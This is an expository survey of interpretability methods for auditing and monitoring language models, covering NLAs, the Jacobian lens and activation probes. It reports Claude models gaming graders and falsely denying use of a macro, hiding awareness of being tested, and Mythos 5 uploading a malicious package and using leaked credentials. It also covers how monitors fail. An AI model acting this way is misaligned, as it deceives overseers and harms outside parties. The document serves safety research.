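FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gave an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs reached about 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6–0.8 after the full training.

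This training does not reward a description for being true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code that only looks like English. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so the verbaliser would have to write about 5 million tokens to describe one layer's activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript. The team considers full coverage impractical beyond roughly that length, so auditors have to choose which passages to read.

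### False details

The descriptions often contain false details, or *confabulations*. In a typical case, the model read a text about Korean historical records, and the NLA identified the subject correctly but named a royal chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They took both patterns into account when interpreting the descriptions.

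They also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so longer training may not reduce it.

All these tests concern claims about the text the model read, which anyone can check against that text. Auditors care more about claims they cannot check this way, such as what the model believed or intended. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might draw a conclusion that the original model never drew. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder has much less capacity to do this.

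### The auditing game with AI agents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then reran the auditing game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the target. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the documents about the fictional study. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause of the behaviour without access to the training data. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any version of the test.

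In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations. In some of these descriptions, the behaviour was described as an instance of "known reward model biases". Reading the descriptions helped the agent connect an odd habit to a general goal, but it did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

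The result is impressive because the dictionary method had failed without the documents. But the team placed the NLA at a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model included specific biases but not the general concept. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Also, agents whose only tool was a search of the pretraining data found the documents almost immediately, so they did not need the NLA.

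### The Jacobian lens

One way to read an activation with less compute is to find which words it tends to promote. Neuronpedia gives the example of asking, "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The open model Qwen answers correctly without writing any intermediate steps, though it presumably has to identify the animal as a spider first. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, is meant to find such unstated concepts in the middle layers. Shone and Dunlap used it to translate a neuron's output into words.

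A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case, each entry measures how much one number in the final residual stream would change if one number in an earlier layer changed slightly. According to *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, the lens averages these tables:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

Here hₗ(t) is the residual stream at layer l and token t, and h_final(t′) is the final residual stream at the same token or a later one. The average covers many prompts and pairs of positions. Because the average includes later tokens, the lens can detect a concept that the model is not about to write next.

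To read a new activation, researchers multiply it by Jₗ, rescale the result and compare it with the model's output vector for each word:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

The matrix W contains the output vectors, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In a made-up example that ignores the rescaling, suppose an activation is (1, 1), the vector for "web" is (1, 0) and the vector for "spider" is (0, 1). Comparing the activation directly with these vectors gives both words a score of 1. If Jₗ first turns the activation into (0.5, 2), "web" scores 0.5 and "spider" scores 2.

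The replication fitted its lens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts. The lens consists of one matrix per layer, so reading an activation takes little computation compared with writing a 500-token description. Its output also leaves less room for made-up details. But the lens produces single words, which show little about how concepts relate. For example, "test" and "suspicious" could describe the model's representation of its own situation or the plot of a story.

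Averaging also limits the J-lens, which uses the same matrix for every prompt. It shows what an activation usually leads to, which may differ from what that activation led to in the case under investigation. An attribution graph instead uses the connections that were active on one prompt.

Some positions also contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. In October 2026, Anthropic described a refined version, the J++ lens, which sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also calculates the derivatives differently and filters out irrelevant words. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in Anthropic's tests it recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than the original lens.

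The J-lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper, and one commentary in the collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues independently replicates some findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, also written at Anthropic's request, accepts the main claims and predicts that the lens will be useful but limited in audits, mainly for suggesting explanations of unusual behaviour.

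### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in this exploratory way when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to have inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian.

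This pattern led the team to suspect that someone had translated a training prompt into English but left its response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The case is convincing because these examples are evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA. If its description had been wrong, the search would have found nothing.

Circuit tracing was also useful in one case from the audit. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA descriptions, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The descriptions included words related to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

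To check this explanation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew an attribution graph. The graph contained a feature for numbers ending in 91, already active while the model processed the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's result. Both influenced the final answer, but the 91 feature had the stronger effect. This supports the account of where the answer came from, but not the judgement about intent. The team suggests generating explanations with NLAs, then testing them with more resource-intensive methods.

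### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The most important finding was that NLA descriptions can suggest a model suspects a test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. One test checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In the transcript that the team examined, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, one NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

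If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence about how it will act in real use. To find out how common such suspicions were, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model look for references to testing in the NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a transcript as aware if even one of the 50 descriptions had such a reference. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time.

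Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so the team varied conditions that should make it more or less suspicious:

- **Tests and real use.** The descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, only two were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
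- **Steering.** The team calculated a direction by comparing activations for a prompt that said the model was being tested with activations for a similar prompt that did not. Adding this direction increased the references to testing on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced them.
- **More realistic prompts.** They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like ordinary requests. The references became less frequent or stayed the same, although several of the differences were within the noise.

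These results are good evidence that the NLA responds to something in the model related to being tested. The steering experiment is the most direct evidence, since it changes the activations without changing the prompt. The other two results are less conclusive, because a verbaliser that inferred testing from a conversation's subject would also mention tests more often on artificial prompts than on realistic ones.

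The percentages don't estimate how strongly the model believed it was in a test. With 50 samples per transcript, a false reference in one description out of 1,000 would flag about 4.9% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the written reasoning did, apparently because the random tokens seldom fell near the relevant passage. The team therefore recommends using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

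In a related case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to write a program without macros (reusable blocks of code). It used one anyway and added a line declaring that it had not. Its written output contained no explanation, but the NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

To test whether such descriptions capture something that affects behaviour, the team gave Opus 4.6 a toy problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team then edited the description so that even numbers carried a penalty, and ran both versions through the reconstructor:

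v = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text

Adding a multiple of the vector v to the model's activations at a single token made odd answers much more common. The edit did not refer to the answer or the user's request, so the description seems to have captured how the model represented the reward. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

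### Internals in system cards

Developers publish the results of these audits in *system cards*, the reports that accompany a new model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The auditors picked out features with a large estimated effect on the output, including ones labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

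In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. A model that knowingly breaks a rule needs a different remedy from one that misunderstands it. Anthropic also found that the model did not always mention its awareness of being tested or graded. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the report, about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks especially open to cheating showed hidden awareness of grading, and in 6% the model actively exploited it.

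These analyses found the right kind of problem but did not show how serious it could become. In a later assessment of incidents involving Mythos 5 and other Claude models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that had no intended solution within its scope. Tools for reading internals do not make up for a missing test, because an auditor can only read the activations that a test produces.

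### Investigating the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in the cybersecurity exercises it conducts before releasing a model. In each exercise, Claude had to break into a fictional system and retrieve secret data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

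Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic used several methods to find out whether the model really thought this was a simulation.

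| Method | Finding about Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Reading its written reasoning | It clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its actions |
| Showing the same evidence to fresh copies, one piece at a time | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Interrupting it with questions | It acknowledged possible real harm 13% of the time, or 27% if told that the answer was private |
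| Stating unambiguously that a target was on the real internet, then rerunning the model | It stopped uploading the package by the original route in every run |
| Reading its activations | There were weak signs that some statements did not match, or were more confident than, its internal state |

The case for biased reasoning therefore rests mainly on behavioural experiments. The comparison with fresh copies shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but usually didn't during the task. Rerunning an edited transcript requires access to the same model, but not to its activations.

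Anthropic read the activations mainly with NLAs and the *template lens*, or T-lens. The T-lens compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a given word in a large body of text. It only gives each word a score, so it cannot add a false explanation. Anthropic treated a concept as meaningful evidence when both tools detected it. Because neither tool traces a circuit, their agreement shows that a concept was present but does not show that it caused the action.

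The activations also weakly supported the view that another model, an internal research system, had rationalised the evidence to continue its task. For Claude Opus 4.7, the summary of findings relies on the written reasoning, in which the model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. Across all the incidents, the investigators trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers most, partly because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

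The Mythos 5 incident is a good argument against relying on text, however. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read Claude's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the incident because they also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Evidence from activations is most valuable in cases like this, where the written explanation may be wrong. But the transcript covered 1,881 actions, far too many for anyone to examine with an NLA at every token.

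In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have improved through training or recognised that they were being tested.

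The same doubt applies to Anthropic's own simulation of the PyPI case. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Comparing NLA readings across more and less realistic versions of the simulation could help show whether the newer models did better because they suspected it wasn't real, but the readings are too rough to settle the question alone.

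Other investigators have also relied heavily on written records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used transcripts to investigate an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and published its findings in August 2026. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs because current models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do. A more capable model might tamper with these records, so Rein argues that developers should protect the systems that store and display them as critical security infrastructure.

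Reading activations would only partly solve that problem. Investigators usually recompute the activations by running the model on the saved transcript. If someone, or the model itself, has altered the transcript, the recomputed activations will differ from those in the original conversation.

### Evidence for low risk

A developer eventually has to combine this evidence into a judgement about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. The case draws on experience with earlier models, the training process and the alignment assessment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

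Interpretability is a small part of such arguments. An earlier risk report by Anthropic lists exploratory interpretability as one of several reasons to think that a model could not undermine its own assessment, along with the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and tests of its ability to commit sabotage. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the alignment risk section of the November system card as an update to the existing assessment, so the August argument still matters for those models.

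METR examined that argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the review process.

The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight". They took on the work before Anthropic published an update on independent evaluators, and they did not have the access to information that the update describes. They expect different terms for future reviews. Reviewers who work only from a developer's report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they cannot check the measurements behind it, including any readings of the models' activations.

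## What is read from deployed models while they run?

Activation probes are the only white-box method in regular use on deployed models. Google runs them on versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Anthropic has built a probe-based system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both companies use probes mainly against misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A separate language model can also catch such requests by reading the conversation, but it adds a lot of computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku raises the cost of running Sonnet by about 25%.

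### From token scores to one decision

A linear probe calculates a score at every token:

sₜ = w·xₜ + b

This is the earlier probe formula without the function σ, applied to the activation xₜ at each token t. A conversation may have thousands of tokens, though, and the system needs a single decision about whether to raise an alarm. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

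Averaging token scores fails on long inputs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a harmful request has 40 tokens that score 4 each, and that harmless tokens score −1. With 10 harmless tokens around the request, the average is (160 − 10) / 50 = 3. If someone pastes the same request into a document of 100,000 harmless tokens, the average falls to almost −1, which is the average for entirely harmless text.

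Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore tried an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight:

eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁

They set α to 0.5, so the current token counts for half of e, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. The final score is the highest value e reaches in the text. In the example, e climbs to almost 4 during the harmful request, however long the document is. But a single odd token can also cause an alarm. If one harmless token scores 6, e jumps from −1 to 2.5.

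A longer window is less sensitive to such spikes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, introduced the *max of rolling means*, which averages the scores in every window of a fixed number of consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. With a window of 10 tokens, the odd token produces a score of only (6 − 9) / 10 = −0.3, while the harmful request still scores 4.

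*Attention probes* learn which tokens to count. A small MLP first converts each activation xₜ into a shorter vector yₜ. The probe then has two learned vectors, q for the weight of each token and v for its score:

S = Σₜ exp(q·yₜ)(v·yₜ) / Σₜ exp(q·yₜ)

Most attention probes have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results. The system can keep running totals of the fraction's numerator and denominator, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token.

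### What a probe costs

Multiplying two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adding the results takes about 2d operations. A probe that reads all L layers of a model therefore needs about 2Ld operations per token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work this out for Gemma 3 27B, assuming 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

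Running the model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, or 2 × 27 billion = 54 billion operations. The probe adds about 0.0007% to this, and would add less than 0.003% even if both the number of layers and the size of the activations doubled. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, which is 15% of the main model's computation and more than 20,000 times the probe's.

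This arithmetic does not include the work of getting activations to the probe. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) points out that most tools for reading activations were built for offline research and do not run inside the software that serves live traffic. That software processes tokens from many users' requests together, so a probe needs extra code to match each activation to the right request. Khatri's open-source library does this for vLLM, a widely used serving engine.

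Reflection AI measured the full overhead of running a probe with about 350,000 parameters alongside its large model Beam (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). With 64 users at once, the model produced 0.6% fewer tokens per second, and the probe occupied one additional GPU. This overhead is far larger than expected from the probe's arithmetic alone, but still small compared with running a second language model on every request.

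### How good the early probes were

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. They compared the probes with dedicated classifiers of several sizes. The probe with a moving average performed about as well as a classifier that used 2% as much computation as the main model. The probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%.

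They also tested a *suffix probe*, which ends the prompt with a question asking whether the request is harmful and reads the activation at the last token. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at that token. The probe performed about as well as the moving average, but the model has to process the extra text for every request.

A copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, needed more computation than the probes but slightly outperformed a dedicated classifier that needed about 25% of the main model's computation. Although the probes were not the most accurate option, they needed little computation, which made them useful for deciding which prompts a stronger classifier should examine. When the moving-average probe or the retrained layer was used to select those prompts, the total computation for classification fell more than tenfold without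 a significant loss of accuracy on the test set.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only what users send, so they cannot detect harm that first appears in the model's reply.

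The training set had 3,175 examples, almost all of them short. Users can send Gemini about a million tokens at once, so the team built long test prompts by combining short requests with whole code repositories. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99.13% of the attacks in these prompts. An ordinary attention probe missed 87.88% of them, but only about 10% of short attacks.

The formula for the attention probe suggests why. Suppose the probe has learned to give each of 40 harmful tokens a weight of exp(5) ≈ 148 and each harmless token a weight of 1. Among 1,000 harmless tokens, the harmful ones have 86% of the total weight. Among a million, they have only 0.6%, because the small weights of the harmless tokens add up.

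Kramár and colleagues tried replacing the weighted average with a maximum. Their *MultiMax* probe takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results:

S = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ·yₜ)

Extra harmless text can no longer dilute the score, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. One version of MultiMax caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The probe that the team selected for further tests calculates an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest average.

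| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks spread over several turns | False alarms on ordinary short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

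Training on long prompts also solved the problem but was 22 times as expensive, because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. The new design achieved a similar result after training only on short examples. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, to try about 2,500 probe designs. It arrived at similar solutions based on a maximum.

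The selected probe still missed about a quarter of attacks that develop over several turns, twice as many as Flash, though the training set contained only 41 such examples.

Whether the probe or Flash is better overall depends on how much each type of error matters. To combine the results, Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. On this measure, the probe's error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. With an earlier weighting that counted missed attacks a fifth as much, the errors were 0.88% for the probe and 1.32% for Flash. Running the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running Flash.

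Using the probe and Flash together gave the best results. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to Flash if the score is in between. With the best thresholds, the combination sent fewer than 10% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is clear, but the difference in error is uncertain because the error bars overlap.

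These findings informed the probes that Google put into Gemini, although the deployed versions may differ from those in the paper. Probes become less reliable when attackers try to evade them, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published Anthropic's system in the same month. It concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike Google's, its probe reads every layer instead of one and monitors the model's reply as well as the user's request.

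A probe that monitors a reply as the model writes it must give a score at every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole conversation. A harmful conversation may begin with an innocent question about chemistry. If training treated every token in that conversation as harmful, it would penalise the probe for correctly giving the opening a low score.

The solution is to weight the tokens by the probe's own scores. The training objective for one conversation is

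loss = Σₜ pₜ · error(y, σ(s̄ₜ)), where pₜ = exp(s̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(s̄ₖ/τ)

Here y is the label, s̄ₜ is the average score over the last 16 tokens, and the constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, if the harmless opening of a harmful conversation scores −3 and a later position scores 3, their weights are about 0.2% and 99.8%, so the low score adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless conversation, the same rule puts most of the weight on the highest score, so training strongly discourages false alarms. The weighting and the averaging each made the probe more accurate, and using both worked best.

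In the full system, the probe scores every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

s_final = 0.55 · s_probe + 0.45 · s_classifier

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system's decisions do not affect users. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. The table below compares the system with three others that do not use probes.

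| System | Computation, relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempted attacks | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate models read the request and the reply | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One model reads both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A small model screens, a larger one checks | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| A probe screens, a larger model checks | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

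The reduction in computation is the clearest gain. The evidence on security is weaker than it looks in the table, because the lowest rate comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the system above it in the table, testers would have expected to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. The gain in refusals is also smaller than it looks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% in an earlier paper, but in their own comparison the older system's rate was 0.073%. Both of the other systems in that comparison refused less than the new one.

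The probe takes little compute, and combining it with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

### Following a conversation as it changes

Using the highest score in a conversation has a drawback for long tasks. Once that score crosses the threshold, it stays above it, even if the model refuses the harmful request and the conversation moves on.

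Alfano and colleagues addressed this with a recurrent probe, which keeps a small internal state and updates it at each token. Its score can rise during a harmful request, fall when the model refuses, and rise again if the model later starts to help. To train the probe, they split conversations into chunks that each contained one request, action or explanation, and had language models label every chunk separately.

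When the probe and a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model, were each set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and the text monitor caught 72.7%. The result shows that a probe can outperform a large model that reads the text, at least on data like the probe's training data. But the probe was trained and tested on the same kind of chunk labels, so some of its advantage may come from learning how the labelling procedure defines harm.

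### Why a probe is only a first screen

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A probe that detects 90% of harmful requests and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless ones would produce

- 100 × 0.90 = 90 true alerts
- 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Only about 8% of the alerts are correct. If the system blocked every flagged request, it would turn away 11 innocent users for each harmful request it stopped. If only 10 requests were harmful, the system would raise 9 correct alerts and still about 1,000 false ones.

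A second classifier can remove most of the false alerts, and it has to read only 1,090 requests instead of a million. If it confirmed 95% of the true alerts and dismissed 98% of the false ones, about 86 true and 20 false alerts would remain. It may do worse in practice, since harmless requests that trigger the probe are probably harder to classify than average.

A second classifier also allows the probe to be more sensitive. Anthropic's probe flags 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 requests per million, which would be unacceptable if each flag led to a refusal. Google's selected probe has a false alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts, which would also mean about 7,000 false alerts per million requests.

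Common measures of accuracy can be misleading. Researchers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.922, where 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 positive cases. This can happen if, for example, every harmful case scores higher than 92% of the harmless ones and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, but no harmful case reaches a threshold that only the top 5% of harmless cases exceed.

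False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because a monitor checks a single task many times. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% at each step and the steps are independent, a harmless task with 200 steps has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). In Gao's tests, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7–20.0%.

Setting a reliable threshold also takes many harmless examples. One of Gao's datasets had only 23 independent ones for this purpose. Even if none of the 23 caused an alarm, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 examples without a false alarm.

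### Why developers want more than text

Misuse usually leaves evidence in the text, since a user has to ask for help and the model has to give it. The main benefit of a probe in these cases is finding that evidence with little compute. Misbehaviour by the model itself may leave less evidence in the text, and OpenAI's internal monitoring for misalignment starts with activation probes.

Until now, the best evidence of what a model is trying to do has often been its written reasoning. *Rogue AI Agents: Is Surface-Level Monitoring Enough?*, a LessWrong post by an interpretability researcher, calls it arguably the most valuable signal monitors have. But the written reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from an answer the user suggested. It may also be too garbled for people to follow.

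Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can complete only a limited number of steps before it produces the next token. For longer problems, it has to write intermediate results and read them back, which lets a monitor read them too. As models learn to do more within the layers, less of their reasoning appears in the text. The earlier findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that this is already happening. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking.

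Activations do not have this problem, because a model cannot produce an output without computing them. It is less clear whether probes can extract information that the text lacks. The LessWrong post says a probe may partly recover evidence already in the conversation. It also describes research by the UK AI Security Institute on models that deliberately underperform. In the earlier experiments, probes did well while a text monitor got worse on harder tasks. In later experiments with larger models and harder tasks, the probes got worse too.

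One post reports on probes trained on activations from just before an AI agent uses a tool, such as a program that changes account settings. The probes predicted whether the action was risky with 90.3% accuracy in one open model and 88.5% in another. Simple probes on the residual stream were more accurate than probes on sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to interpret. However, a text classifier might have done equally well, since the agent's next action is often clear from its instructions.

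Better evidence comes from cases that only the probe catches, such as the reward hacks that Goodfire's probes found and text monitors missed. Even these cases may show only that the text monitors were weak. A stricter test would be to train a text classifier on the same examples as the probe and compare the two on cases where the written reasoning looks harmless.

### Detecting a property without explaining it

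A probe reduces thousands of numbers to one, so very different activations can have the same score. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, where the first measures how much a text discusses security flaws and the second measures whether someone intends to exploit them. If most detailed discussions of security flaws in the probe's training data were harmful, the probe might learn the direction w = (1, 1). A student asking about a famous attack might have the activation (3, 0) and an attacker (1, 2), and both would score 3.

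Real probes show a similar pattern. Google's selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts, which suggests that it responds partly to the subject. Flash flagged even more of these questions, 14.1%, so the problem is not unique to probes. Unlike a probe, though, Flash can be asked to explain its decisions, even if its explanations may be unreliable. Anthropic's probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

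Scoring every token helps a reviewer locate the problem within a request. In one example from Alfano and colleagues, the score rises from near zero over 19 tokens of a harmful request, and the probe raises an alarm at the first token above the threshold. The score does not show whether the model had recognised a harmful purpose or only a run of technical terms, or whether it would have used that information in its answer. To find out, the reviewer would have to trace what produced the activation and what the model did with it.

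## How far can a circuit be trusted as evidence?

Tracing what a model did with an activation is useful as evidence only if another competent analyst with the same model and tools would reach a compatible conclusion. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether circuits meet this condition, to find out whether a company could rely on a circuit in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

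### One behaviour, thousands of analyses

Mahale studied one task, indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers often use. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". Unlike an attribution graph, each circuit in this study covers the whole task.

Software can search for such a circuit automatically. It treats the model as a graph, which in this case has 32,491 edges connecting the input, 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs and the output. It runs the model on normal prompts and on corrupted ones, for instance with the names changed. It then estimates how much replacing each edge's value would change the answer, and keeps the edges with the largest effects. To test the result, it replaces the values on all the other edges and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

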